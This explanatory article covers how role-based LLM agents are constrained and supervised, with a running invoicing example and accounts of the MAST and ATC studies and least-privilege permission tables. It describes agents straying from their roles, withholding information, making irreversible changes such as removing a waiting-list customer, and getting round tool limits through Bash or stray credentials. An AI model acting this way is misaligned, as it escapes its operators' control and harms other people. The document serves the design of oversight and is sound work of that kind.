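# Role-based AI agents and how they regulate one another

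## What is a role-based agent, and how can one agent regulate another?

A role-based AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with tools and standing instructions for a particular job. Developers combine these agents into teams in which, for example, one agent writes code, another tests it, and a third keeps track of what the customer ordered. Some agents in a team watch others. How well that works depends a good deal on how the watched agent runs and which parts of that process the watching agent can access.

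Suppose a firm sells invoicing software. A customer complains that an invoice with three lines of £10.03 each shows £6.03 of tax at 20 per cent, when the tax on the total is £6.02. The software rounds the tax on each line before adding it up. The firm gives its software agent a ticket (a written work order) to fix the rounding. The agent opens the code, finds that the logs don't record the unrounded amounts, and starts to rewrite the logging library. An hour later, the logging has improved but the invoices are still wrong by a penny. The firm also runs a project-management agent, which should notice the detour and bring the software agent back to the ticket.

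### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or run a test by itself. The essay *What can agents actually do?* explains how a program supplies that ability. A programmer defines a list of tools, which are functions such as "read this file" or "run the tests", and the program sends the list to the model with every request. The model returns either ordinary text or a suggested tool call, with the name of the tool and the values to use. The program might refuse the suggestion because the user lacks permission, or because the agent has used that tool too often. If it accepts, it runs the tool, adds the result to the context window (the text the model takes in on one request) and calls the model again.

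OpenAI's *Running agents*, a guide to the company's toolkit for building agents, describes the same cycle, except that the model can also hand the task to another agent. The program then switches to that agent and continues the loop. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer with no tool calls remaining.

The word "agent" had no settled meaning for some time. Willison (2025) collected 211 definitions on Twitter before adopting a short one in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." He considered adding that a user must set the goal but decided against it, because in some systems another language model sets it. One example is a manager agent, which sets goals for other agents, assigns their tasks or approves their requests.

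The program puts a standing text, the system prompt, at the start of every request. OpenAI's *Agent definitions* describes its contents as "the job, constraints, and style" for the agent. An agent's role, meaning the responsibilities that somebody has assigned to it, is usually in the system prompt. Its permitted operations are the tools and actions that the surrounding program will run for it, regardless of what the system prompt contains. The software agent's role might be to fix defects in the invoicing code, and its permitted operations might be to read and edit files and run commands.

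A multi-agent system consists of several such loops that exchange messages. An agent delegates when it passes another agent a subtask and the context needed to do it. OpenAI advises developers to start with a single agent and add more only where part of the work needs separate ownership or different instructions, tools or approval rules.

There are two ways to regulate an agent without retraining or replacing its model. One is to add text to the context window, which the model may or may not act on. The other is to change what the program does with the model's output.

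### Talebirad and Nadiri's framework

Talebirad and Nadiri (2023), in *Multi-Agent Collaboration*, gave an early formal description of these teams. They draw a team as a graph whose points are agents and plugins (their term for tools and outside services) and whose lines are the channels between them. Each agent is a tuple, or ordered list, of five elements, written *A* = (*L*, *R*, *S*, *C*, *H*). The last column below fills in the tuple for the invoicing firm's software agent.

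| Element | Meaning | The software agent |
|---|---|---|
| *L* | The language model and its settings, such as how random its output is | A coding model on a low-randomness setting |
| *R* | The role, as a set of responsibilities | Fix defects in the invoicing code |
| *S* | The state: what the agent has learned so far, and its current focus | Has read the tax module; now planning a new logging library |
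| *C* | Whether the agent may create new agents (true or false) | False |
| *H* | The set of agents that it may halt | Empty |

For the project-management agent, *H* would contain the software agent.

A plugin consists of functions, a configuration and usage constraints. A plugin for the firm's code repository might have functions for reading and writing files, an access key as its configuration, and a constraint that bars writing outside the tax module. An agent's permitted operations therefore depend on which plugins it has a channel to and on the constraints on those plugins, not on the agent's role.

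An agent whose *C* is true can add agents to the team. It gives each new agent a role, a goal and some connections. The new agent's properties and connections must be a subset of its creator's, so that no agent can create one with more power than it has. Talebirad and Nadiri also think that a creator needs to be able to halt the agents it has created. When an agent receives a halt signal, it stops at once, then waits for instructions or falls back on a default action.

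Their Supervisor Agent regularly uses this power. It follows the main agent's progress and task list, gives feedback, and checks recent activity for signs that the agent is stuck in a loop or has strayed from its task. When it finds such signs, it halts the main agent, which must then change course. The idea was a response to Auto-GPT, an open-source program that had GPT-4 chain its own steps towards a user's goal. Auto-GPT tended to get stuck in loops and could not detect when it was stuck or off task.

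Talebirad and Nadiri proposed all of this but ran no experiments on it. *H* records which agents an agent may stop but includes no rule for when to stop them. This omission matters because a review of recent activity does not by itself show whether the new logging library is a distraction or the quickest way to see where the penny goes. Their sketch of a software team also does not describe a channel from the product manager to the developer, which the invoicing firm needs. In the sketch, the product manager works with the user-experience designer, while the architect and the tester work with the developer. An "oracle agent" comments on everyone's performance, but it keeps no memory between requests, so it could detect a loop only if another part of the system sent it the history.

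The parts of the framework have older sources. Role-based access control attaches permissions to job functions and then assigns people to those functions; NIST's *Role-Based Access Control*, a page from the US standards institute, credits the original paper to Ferraiolo and Kuhn in 1992. Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, remarked that the "user" in such a system could also be an autonomous agent, but they left duties out of their models, so that a role in their sense settles what its holder may do and is silent on what its holder must do. (*R* in the 2023 tuple is nearly the reverse, which is a good reason to keep the words "role" and "permitted operations" apart.)

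Meyer (1992), in *Applying “Design by Contract”*, treated a call between pieces of software as a contract. The caller must meet certain preconditions, the called routine must then deliver certain results, and the condition that fails identifies the party at fault. A role contract applies the same idea to agents. It is an explicit list of what an agent in a given role must and must not do. Under such a contract, if the rounding ticket was too vague to act on, whoever wrote it is at fault.

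The idea of supervision comes from the study of organisations. Henry Mintzberg, in a 1979 book and in the article *Structure in 5's*, listed direct supervision as one of five ways to coordinate work and associated it with organisations that are small, young or in a crisis. Lunenburg summarises direct supervision as one person being responsible for the work of others.

### A role definition in current software

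In today's frameworks a role definition can be one short file. Anthropic documents such a format for Claude Code, its coding agent, in which a main agent delegates tasks to "subagents". Each file has a header of named fields, of which only the name and the description are compulsory, followed by a body of ordinary prose. The invoicing firm's software agent, written to that format, might look like this:

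```
---
name: invoice-developer
description: Fixes defects in the invoicing code, one ticket at a time
tools: Read, Grep, Glob, Edit, Bash
model: sonnet
maxTurns: 40
---
You are a software developer on the invoicing product.
Work only on the ticket you receive. Do not refactor code
that the ticket does not mention. When you finish, return
a summary of the change and the test results.
```

The main agent uses the description to choose a subagent for a task. The body becomes the subagent's system prompt. The `tools` line lists the permitted operations, here reading, searching and editing files and running commands through Bash. `maxTurns` limits the number of passes through the loop. Other fields include `disallowedTools`, a list of forbidden tools; `permissionMode`, which governs how the program handles actions that need approval; and `hooks`, scripts that can run before a tool call and block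 it.

Claude Code enforces the header by withholding any tool that the `tools` line omits, but an instruction in the body, such as "do not refactor", works only if the model complies. However, Anthropic points out that a subagent without the Edit tool can still change files through Bash. Claude Code also ignores unrecognised field names without reporting an error, so a firm that misspells `disallowedTools` gets a subagent with every tool it meant to take away.

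Most of the 2023 tuple is recognisable here. A definition still specifies the model and the role, and the right to create agents is now a tool called Agent that the definition can include or leave out. But no field lists the agents that this one may halt. There is also no longer a rule that a created agent can never have more reach than its creator. Subagents normally inherit their tools from the main conversation, but a field called `mcpServers` can connect a subagent to outside tool servers that the main conversation cannot use.

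CrewAI's *Agents*, the documentation for another framework, uses more workplace language. Every agent needs a role, a goal and a backstory, and one sample backstory is "Expert Python developer with 10 years of experience". CrewAI's defaults are stricter than Claude Code's. By default, a CrewAI agent has no tools, cannot delegate, and must give its best answer after 20 iterations. A Claude Code subagent whose definition has no `tools` line inherits most of the main conversation's tools.

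### Four ways to regulate an agent

The invoicing firm can deal with the logging detour by instructing the agent, limiting its operations, supervising it, or having its peers check it. These methods apply at different points in the work.

Instruction happens before the agent acts. The firm writes the role into the system prompt and the task into the ticket, and it can add a role contract to compare the result against later. This takes little effort and covers cases that nobody foresaw, since a sentence such as "work only on the ticket" applies to logging libraries and to anything else. But the model has to interpret the instruction, and the software agent could treat better logs as part of the rounding job. That would be goal drift, the pursuit of a subgoal at the expense of the overall task. In role drift, an agent takes over functions that belong to another role, as the software agent would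 if it began to decide which tickets the firm should work on next.

Limits on operations apply at each tool call, whatever the model has written. The firm cannot remove the editing tool, because the agent needs it to fix the rounding. It could add a hook that blocks edits to the logging folder, but someone would have to think of that folder in advance and be sure that no ticket would ever require a change there. *Balancing Autonomy and Alignment* (Händler, 2023) describes the general problem that a highly autonomous team of agents may handle complex tasks efficiently but risks straying from its purpose, while a team tightly bound to its purpose may lack the flexibility to respond to new situations. If the penny error came from a shared number-formatting routine, an agent confined to the tax module could find the cause but not fix it.

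A supervising agent works during the run, so it can respond to a detour nobody predicted. It needs a record of what the other agent is doing, a standard to judge that record by, and some power to act on its judgement. At the invoicing firm, the record would be the list of recent tool calls and the standard would be the ticket. The project-management agent would find a dozen edits to the logging library and none to the tax module. It might then send the software agent a message to return to the rounding and open a separate ticket for the logs, or it might halt the run. The message is only more text in the software agent's context window and has the same weakness as any other instruction. The program enforces a halt regardless of what the software agent does.

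Some people would not build a supervising agent at all. *What can agents actually do?* argues that anyone who relies on a language model to enforce something important will fail, and that ordinary software should do the enforcing. This applies to a supervising agent, which is itself a language model in a loop. The essay presents the rule as a lesson from practice, without measurements, and ordinary software has no obvious way to tell a useful detour from a useless one. Willison's objection is about who answers for the outcome. He quotes a 1979 IBM training slide that says a computer can never be held accountable and so must never make a management decision. This objection would stand even if the project-management agent were right every time. The usual reply is to keep a person responsible for what the agent decides.

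In peer oversight, agents of equal standing check each other's work, with no manager over them. Talebirad and Nadiri describe a very simple version in which one agent gives feedback on a response and a connected agent refines it. At the invoicing firm, a testing agent could run the three-line invoice through the new code and find the tax still at £6.03, and a reviewing agent could compare two thousand changed lines with a ticket about rounding. Either would expose the detour, but only once the software agent had handed over its work and the hour had been lost. A peer also couldn't order the software agent back to the ticket, only return the work with a comment. But checking whether the tax on a finished invoice is £6.02 is easier than the project-management agent's task, which is to judge from a dozen edits to a logging library where an unfinished piece of work is heading.

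## How far does a written role hold an agent to its job?

A model can depart from its written role at any point in a run, and two research groups have measured how often this happens. One group attributed 1.5 per cent of the failures it found to agents disobeying their roles. The other found that agents guided only by a prompt stepped out of role in 27 to 33 per cent of their messages on one benchmark. These figures could both describe the same team of agents, because the first is a share of failures and the second is a share of messages.

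### Role failures in the MAST study

The lower figure comes from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They collected 1,642 traces, each the full log of one team's attempt at a task, from seven frameworks. Two of these, ChatDev and MetaGPT, imitate software companies, with agents in roles such as chief executive, programmer and tester. Six experts began with 150 traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines, and noted whatever went wrong, without a fixed list of faults, until they found no new kinds of fault. Their list became MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which has 14 failure modes in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and faulty verification of the work.

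To test the definitions, three annotators labelled 15 traces in rounds of five, revising the wording between rounds where they disagreed. By the end, their agreement averaged 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is high, but the annotators had spent about ten hours resolving disagreements over a few traces. OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full collection. Its kappa against the human labels was 0.77, and it missed about a quarter of the failures the humans had marked.

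Disobeying a role specification made up 1.5 per cent of the failures. Failed checks were more than eleven times as common, with missing or incomplete verification at 8.2 per cent and incorrect verification at 9.1 per cent. The most common failure, at 15.7 per cent, was repeating a step already done. The percentages for all 14 types of failure add up to 100, so they are shares of the failures found, not the proportion of runs in which an agent left its role.

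How often agents disobeyed their written roles depended heavily on the model and also on the framework. In ChatDev, Cemri and colleagues found role disobedience in 4 of 100 runs with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and in 45 of 100 with the much smaller CodeLlama-7B. In MetaGPT, the counts for the same two models were 1 and 12. All the models in the study are now old, so these figures are a poor guide to how often a current model would disobey.

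Newer evidence on verification comes from *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026), which applied MAST to single agents that diagnose faults in cloud software. With Gemini-3-Flash, incorrect verification appeared in 66 per cent of failed runs and 14 per cent of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94 and 50 per cent. The paper also gives overall shares that match those from 2025 almost to the decimal, including the 1.5 per cent for roles. Because its agents work alone and cannot misunderstand one another, these shares appear to be reprinted from the earlier work rather than a replication of it.

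### What better role descriptions achieved

Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair the failures. In ChatDev, the chief product officer had ended discussions with the chief executive before the two had dealt with all the customer's constraints. The researchers rewrote the prompts to set out who reports to whom and to let only the superior agent end a conversation. They also told the tester to look for edge cases and not to settle for superficial ones. With the same model, ChatDev's completion rate on programming tasks rose from 25.0 to 34.4 per cent.

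The test had 32 tasks, so the rise was from eight to eleven. Three extra tasks could easily be luck, and the new prompts changed both the tester's instructions and the lines of authority, so it isn't clear which change helped. ChatDev did slightly better, completing 13 tasks, when the team had to keep revising until the chief technology officer confirmed that it had satisfied every review. On HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, the original score was already 89.6 per cent, so neither repair could add much. The score rose to 90.3 per cent with the new prompts and 91.5 per cent with the revision requirement.

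A second trial, on school mathematics, was repeated six times and is more informative. The original team, a pair of GPT-4 agents built in the AG2 framework, answered 84.75 per cent of the problems correctly. A clearer prompt with a section on verification raised this to 89.75 per cent. Dividing the work among a problem solver, a coder and a verifier gave 85.5 per cent, which was statistically indistinguishable from the original team's score. With GPT-4o, each change raised the score by between four and five points. More specialised roles therefore helped with GPT-4o but made little difference with GPT-4, and Cemri and colleagues call for more than better prompts.

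### Contracts for agents

If rewording a role has only modest effects, a developer can instead express the role as requirements that a program can check. *Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) does this by adapting Meyer's design by contract. Each role has a behavioural contract consisting of a name, the items the agent must receive before it can start, and the items it must deliver. A reviewer, for example, must deliver a review log. The paper's system, SEMAP, also uses fixed message formats and moves work to the next stage only after it passes a check.

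SEMAP had between 8.3 and 69.6 per cent fewer failures than a similar team built in MetaGPT, depending on the task and the model. The best results were on short functions. On whole programs with GPT-4.1-nano, total failures fell only from 103 to 90, and under-specification failures, which the contracts were meant to prevent, fell from 48 to 46. GPT-4o counted the failures using the MAST method. Mao and colleagues did not test the contracts without the message formats and the staged checks, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the contracts. They also do not report how many tasks the teams completed.

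A contract of this kind would have done little about the logging detour at the invoicing firm. The software agent received a ticket, as the contract requires, and would eventually have delivered some code. The contract doesn't cover what the agent did in between, so someone has to examine its conduct during the run.

### How Agent Trajectory Control checks a message

In *ATC*, Maliha, Pramanik and Jha (2026) propose such a check. Their program, Agent Trajectory Control, examines each message before it enters the agents' shared conversation. It looks for role drift, which they define as a breach of an agent's role contract in a single turn (one agent's contribution). A drifting message can be sensible and even correct. In one of their examples, an agent whose job is to store information recommends option B because it is cheaper. Option B may well be cheaper, but the agent had no authority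 to recommend anything, and the other agents may now treat the choice as settled.

They attribute drift to the agent imitating other agents' planning, checking and executing, which fill up the conversation while the role prompt stays the same. In a pilot sample, messages that strayed from the sender's role tended to resemble other roles, with a correlation of 0.76. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because both measurements come from the same representation of the message, and a message that doesn't fit one role is likely to fit another.

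Suppose the invoicing firm's software agent is about to send this message: "The logs matter more than the rounding, so I am moving the logging ticket to the top. The tester should leave the invoices until I finish." ATC would handle it in six steps.

The firm must first write a role contract that states what each role requires and prohibits. The software agent must work on its current ticket and report the test results when it finishes. It must not reorder tickets or assign work to other agents. The firm also lists the kinds of speech act the role may use, which include asserting, questioning and executing but not delegating.

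**The four scores.** An encoder, which is a model that turns text into a list of numbers, converts the message and its context into a vector. ATC holds a set of 16 vectors for each role, derived from the role's description and from examples of messages that fit it. These vectors span a region called the role's subspace. ATC then calculates:

- *Out-of-role deviation*, the squared length of the part of the message's vector that lies outside the sender's own subspace. Ranking tickets would be unusual among examples of a developer's messages, so this should be high.
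- *Leakage*, the squared length of the part that lies inside the space spanned by all the other roles. Here the message should resemble the project-management agent's.
- *Forbidden speech acts*. A classifier gives its confidence, from 0 to 1, that the message performs each kind of act, and ATC adds up the figures for those that the role may not perform. The instruction to the tester counts as delegating.
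- *Contract breaches*, a plain count of prohibited things that the message does and required things that it omits. This message reorders the tickets and assigns work to the tester, which makes at least two.

ATC multiplies the scores by 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.75 and adds them to get what Maliha and colleagues call role-drift energy. In their pilot, annotators first sorted turns into stable and drifted. The average scores for each group give the following sums.

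| Score | Weight | Stable turns | Drifted turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-role deviation | 1.00 | 0.18 × 1.00 = 0.180 | 0.57 × 1.00 = 0.570 |
| Leakage | 1.00 | 0.11 × 1.00 = 0.110 | 0.49 × 1.00 = 0.490 |
| Forbidden speech acts | 0.50 | 0.07 × 0.50 = 0.035 | 0.36 × 0.50 = 0.180 |
| Contract breaches | 0.75 | 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.038 | 0.31 × 0.75 = 0.233 |
| Role-drift energy | | 0.36 | 1.47 |

The software agent's two breaches alone contribute 1.5, so its message would score above the average drifted turn before ATC added anything else. Most drift is less blatant. Drifted turns averaged 0.31 breaches, and because breaches come in whole numbers, at least 69 in every 100 of those turns broke no item in the contract. A firm that relied only on its written list would have missed them. About 70 per cent of the gap between 0.36 and 1.47 comes from the two vector scores, which depend on examples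 of good messages rather than on rules someone thought to write in advance.

**The corrected target.** ATC next looks for a vector that belongs to the sender's role and is still close to the original message. If *z* is the original vector, it picks the *z′* in the role's subspace that minimises

‖*z′* − *z*‖² + 0.5 ‖*Qz′*‖²

where *Qz′* is the part of *z′* that falls in the other roles' space. The first term keeps the meaning close to the original and the second discourages overlap. It is a discouragement only, because different roles have good reason to share some behaviour, such as asking for clarification. When Maliha and colleagues prohibited all overlap, task success in their largest main test team fell from 76.4 to 69.8 per cent.

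In the regeneration step, a language model rewrites the message using the target, the role and the contract. The software agent's message might become: "The logs do not record the unrounded amounts, and this is slowing down the rounding fix. Should the logging have its own ticket?" This keeps the useful observation and returns the decision about tickets to the project-management agent. It is less clear how the model uses the target, which is a vector. A closed commercial model can read only text, and for that case Maliha and colleagues describe the step only as a revision constrained by the role.

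ATC scores each message again after rewriting it, but the published algorithm releases the rewrite whatever its score, so a bad rewrite goes through. The original message's score has no effect either, since the full version of ATC rewrites every message. A lighter version rewrites only messages that score above a threshold. With the threshold at 0.50, it rewrote about a quarter of all messages and achieved roughly two thirds of the full version's improvement in role consistency.

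The software agent's original detour could pass all six steps. A developer might well say "I am extending the logging library so that I can see the unrounded amounts", and the statement doesn't take over anyone else's function or give anyone orders. The problem is goal drift, which a role check would catch only if the contract prohibited work that isn't in the ticket. Also, every correction that Maliha and colleagues show is a rewritten message, which would not restore a file that the agent had already changed.

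### What the ATC trials found

Maliha and colleagues tested ATC on three benchmarks, including EntCollabBench, a set of business workflows in which specialised agents have separate permissions. The table shows the EntCollabBench results for a team of ten agents that all run on the same model and a team of twelve that run on models from at least five families. Role consistency is the percentage of turns that a judge considered to be in role. Task success is the percentage of workflows completed.

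| Method | Ten agents: role consistency | Ten agents: task success | Twelve agents: role consistency | Twelve agents: task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent does everything | 68.1% | 54.8% | 65.8% | 55.1% |
| Role prompts alone | 72.6% | 61.3% | 67.4% | 59.2% |
| Role prompts, and a role label on each message | 78.9% | 64.7% | 72.6% | 62.9% |
| Fixed workflow | 82.6% | 68.1% | 78.2% | 66.8% |
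| ATC | 91.8% | 74.6% | 93.5% | 76.4% |

Consistency was lower in the larger, mixed team with prompts alone, but slightly higher there with ATC. Simpler measures achieved a good part of the improvement. Labelling each message with its sender's role added five or six points of consistency, and prescribing the order in which agents communicate added about ten. In a further test on the twelve-agent team, Maliha and colleagues directly asked agents to perform another agent's function. Task success with prompts alone dropped to 42.5 per cent, compared with 57.9 for the fixed workflow and 70.8 for ATC.

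Maliha and colleagues also report that average role-drift energy fell from 0.34 to 0.13 in the smaller team and from 0.41 to 0.11 in the larger one. This is weak evidence, because ATC rewrites each message to suit the same role descriptions and contracts that the score is based on, so a fall is expected. The figures are also hard to reconcile with the pilot. If about 30 per cent of the turns under prompts alone had drifted, and the pilot averages held, mean energy should have been around 0.7. They warn that the pilot averages set no limits on the benchmark averages, but either the scale or the meaning of "drifted" seems to have changed between the pilot and the benchmark.

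An automated judge scored role consistency separately, using a fixed rubric that Maliha and colleagues acknowledge may introduce bias. They do not name the model that did the judging or report how often it agreed with people. ATC's rewrites tend to state the sender's role. For example, a verifier's message becomes "The proposed plan requires verification. I will check…" A judge could mark such a message as in role because of its wording. A more basic doubt concerns the agent in the top row of the table, which does everything and so has no boundary to cross. It still scored 68.1 per cent, only 4.5 points below a team of ten with separate role prompts. Maliha and colleagues do not explain which role the judge held it to, so it is uncertain how much of this measure reflects agents keeping to their own jobs.

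Task success is the best evidence for ATC because it does not depend on the drift score or the judge. ATC beat every other method on all three benchmarks and with all three main team designs, including a mixed team of ten. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair faults in real software, it raised the share of faults resolved from 31.8 to 42.3 per cent in the single-model team. But ATC also passes every message through a language model a second time, which may improve the message for reasons unrelated to roles. A fair comparison would have let the other teams rewrite their messages too, without the contract, but the results include no such test.

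The reported call and token counts don't show how much extra work this was. If ATC rewrites every message, the number of model calls should roughly double, but it rose from 12.4 per task with prompts alone to only 15.2 with ATC. The token counts imply about 9,000 generated tokens per call, although the stated settings limit each turn to 512. The counts may measure something other than what their labels suggest.

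Rewriting can also do harm. In an audit of 100 turns in which two roles legitimately overlapped, Maliha and colleagues found harmful corrections in 5.6 per cent. They don't explain how they averaged this figure, which is not a whole number of turns. The share rose to 18.4 per cent when they quadrupled the penalty for overlap.

All the main results are averages of three runs with different random seeds, reported without error ranges, and the models are named in a configuration file but not in the paper. The gains in task success are large enough that chance alone seems an unlikely explanation. But they come from one paper by the system's developers, so a firm would do well to try the role labels and the fixed workflow first.

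### Why the two counts differ so much

MAST records each failure mode as present or absent once per trace, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's description of the published labels. Role consistency is measured by counting turns. If 12 of the 40 messages in a run at the invoicing firm are out of role, counting turns gives a rate of 30 per cent. MAST would mark role disobedience as present, as it would for a single out-of-role message.

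The 1.5 per cent is also small because it is a share of all the failure marks rather than of runs. When ChatDev ran on CodeLlama, role disobedience appeared in 45 of 100 runs but made up under 6 per cent of the 801 marks those 100 runs collected across the 14 failure modes. The share would fall further if the agents repeated themselves more often, even if they kept to their roles just as well as before.

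The teams also differed. A team with ten or twelve narrow roles, where one agent writes to memory and another reads from it, has more role boundaries to cross than a team with a programmer, a reviewer and a tester. Someone looking for the causes of a failed run is also likely to overlook a minor role violation that did no damage, while a judge who checks every message has to record it.

Checking only an agent's messages sometimes misses a departure from its role. Cemri and colleagues describe a run in HyperAgent, a framework for software repair, in which an agent called the Navigator had to find the relevant code for a Planner. The Navigator also worked out a possible fix, which was not its job, but sent the Planner only the code. They labelled this as both role disobedience and withholding information. A check on messages would have found nothing wrong, because the message the Navigator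 sent was entirely in role. If the Navigator had included the fix, ATC might have removed it.

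## What do permitted operations prevent, and what do they leave open?

Agent Trajectory Control examines what an agent writes to its colleagues, while permitted operations determine what the agent can do, regardless of what it writes.

Suppose the invoicing firm wants to keep its software agent from changing the live product. The agent works on a branch, a separate copy of the code, and its changes reach customers only when somebody merges the branch into the main copy. An instruction never to merge would work only if the model followed it. If the firm instead gives the agent no way to merge, the model might still output a merge command, but the surrounding program would reject it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call this program the harness in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government.

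However, the software agent could still merge through the command line it uses to run tests, just as a Claude Code subagent without the Edit tool can still change files through Bash. Removing the merge tool therefore does little to prevent merges unless the server that holds the main copy also rejects the agent's merges.

### Least privilege

Security engineers decide what to allow by the principle of least privilege, which gives a worker access only to the resources it needs for its work. For a team of agents, the result is a mapping *P* from each agent *a* to a subset *P*(*a*) of *T*, the set of all tools in the system. Under least privilege, *P*(*a*) is the smallest subset with which the agent can still do its job.

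*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives a procedure for finding these subsets. The designer lists every process in the business and what each must read and write, groups the processes whose lists largely overlap, and defines one role per group. The designer then checks that no role has access to anything its processes don't need, and splits any role that does. At the invoicing firm, fixing a defect means reading a ticket and the code and writing to a branch. Checking on progress means reading the same things but writing only comments and, if necessary, a pause. The two processes write mostly different things, which is a reason to give them to separate agents.

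*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the principle to a single request. It defines *T<sub>q</sub>* as the minimal set of actions that would fulfil a request *q*, counting the values passed to each tool and the messages sent to other agents. Any action outside *T<sub>q</sub>* is a privilege escalation. This is much stricter than a limit for each role, because *P*(software agent) has to cover every ticket the agent might receive, while *T<sub>q</sub>* for the rounding ticket may include only reading the tax module, changing one function and running the tests. But nobody can list those actions until they know what the fix is, and Ji and colleagues accept that *T<sub>q</sub>* is often unknown in advance.

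Official bodies have run into the same difficulty. In a NIST draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to set least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions are hard to predict. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). The NCCoE project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, has a summary of the responses and is still open for comments, so NIST's planned practical guide may be some way off.

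Cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom give blunter advice in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Calculating tax on other companies' invoices arguably meets neither condition, so a firm that uses an agent for it has even more reason to keep the agent's edits on a branch.

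### The layers of enforcement

A request from the model can meet a limit at four points before it has any effect.

The harness decides which tools to show the model, so it can hide the tool for reordering the ticket queue from an agent that has no use for the queue. This limit takes the least effort to impose, and it also spares the model from choosing among tools it will never need, but an agent with access to a command line can easily get round it.

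The server then checks who is asking. The harness sends a token with each request, which the server uses to determine what the holder may do. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity, warns that people commonly give an agent their own password instead. The server then can't distinguish the agent from the person, and its log attributes the agent's actions to the person. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identity and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. It also recommends tokens that expire quickly and allow only a narrow set of actions on a particular service. OAuth, a widely used standard for granting such tokens, already works with the Model Context Protocol, which many agents use to reach outside tools.

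Long-lived keys are a particular problem when an agent reads many files, because anyone who holds such a key can use it, and people leave keys in configuration files and logs. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited rights may find a stray credential and use it. The software agent might find a maintainer's key in an old release script and use it to merge a change, which the server would accept.

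It also matters when the server checks an agent's rights. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn against checking them only at start-up. Suppose the project-management agent pauses the software agent while a script that the software agent launched is still running. If the pause also cancels the token and the server checks every request, the script's next attempt to change the code will fail, but if the server relies on an earlier approval, the attempt will succeed.

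Limits on arguments, the values that the model supplies with a tool call, are more precise. *What can agents actually do?* gives the example of a refund tool that takes a purchase instead of an amount, so that nobody can trick the agent into refunding too much. The invoicing firm could similarly build a tool for saving code that takes no branch name. The harness would work out the branch from the current ticket, so the model could not use the tool to send its changes to the main copy.

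The last layer is a person's approval. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that the five countries' agencies want people to keep approving high-impact actions. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes a case from August 2026 that suggests why. An AI assistant booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The user had asked for the booking but had not approved this way of getting it.

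People who are asked for approval too often stop checking what they approve. NIST compares this to how people tire of login prompts on their phones and eventually accept one they should have refused. One remedy is to have a person approve a plan in advance, which replaces many interruptions with one decision. Another is to ask only about actions that are hard to undo. Edits to a branch need no approval, because the firm can throw the branch away. A merge does need approval, because even if the firm reverses it, it can't recall the invoices that customers sent in the meantime.

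### A permission table for the invoicing firm

These considerations lead to the following table for the firm's two agents.

| Operation | Software agent | Project-management agent | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read tickets | Current ticket only | Yes | The software agent needs its own order. The project-management agent compares work with the order and needs to know what else is waiting. |
| Read code | Yes | Yes | The project-management agent should see the changes themselves, since the software agent's summary may leave out the detour. |
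| Edit code on the ticket's branch | Yes | No | This is the software agent's job. A project-management agent that edited code would end up judging its own work. |
| Run tests | Yes | No | The software agent has to know whether its fix works. The project-management agent can read the results. |
| Merge a branch | No | No | A person merges, because a mistake would reach customers. |
| Open and reorder tickets | No | Yes | The order of work is a business decision. The software agent can suggest a ticket in a message. |
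| Return work with a comment | No | Yes | The project-management agent needs a way to correct work without doing it. |
| Pause the software agent | No | Yes | A pause ends a detour even if the software agent would ignore a message, and the firm can lift it. |
| Create agents or change permissions | No | No | An agent with this right could obtain any other right in the table. |

The project-management agent's strongest right is the right to pause. If it pauses the software agent by mistake, the firm loses time but no code. In another notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) lists ways to oversee an agent, including a mechanism to interrupt or halt it, live monitoring, alerts and logs.

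Of the permitted operations, running tests may restrict the software agent least. The firm can replace the general command line with a tool that runs one fixed test command, but the tests are code that the agent can edit on its branch, so they can do anything that the machine running them permits. The firm should therefore run them in a sandbox, a closed environment with no credentials and no connection to the main copy.

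### Rights under delegation

An agent that creates or instructs other agents can make such a table ineffective. If the software agent could create a helper with the right to merge, its own lack of that right would hardly matter. Talebirad and Nadiri's subset rule prevents this by requiring *P*(*b*) to lie within *P*(*a*) whenever agent *a* creates agent *b*. NIST mentions a specification called Transaction Tokens that has a similar aim for requests. It would carry the authorisation along a chain of people and agents so that each handover can narrow it.

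The subset rule doesn't help with agents that already exist. Suppose the firm sets up a release agent to merge finished branches, so that nobody has to do it by hand. The software agent sends it a message: "The rounding ticket is done, please merge." But the branch contains a half-rewritten logging library. The release agent has the right to merge, and the software agent has the right to send messages, so every check succeeds and the unfinished work goes live. Security engineers call an agent in the release agent's position a confused deputy. The mistake is also hard to spot in the log, which shows an authorised agent performing an authorised action.

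One response is to test the request against the rights of every agent in the chain. The software agent can't merge, so *P*(software agent) ∩ *P*(release agent) doesn't include merging, and the server rejects the request. But applying this rule to every operation would stop the team from working. The project-management agent has no right to edit code, and its job is to get another agent to edit the right code. The firm has to decide for each operation whether an agent may perform it at a colleague's request or only with proof that the work qualifies. For merging, the release agent could treat the message as a notice that a branch is ready, then look up the test results and a person's approval itself.

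### Mandatory access control

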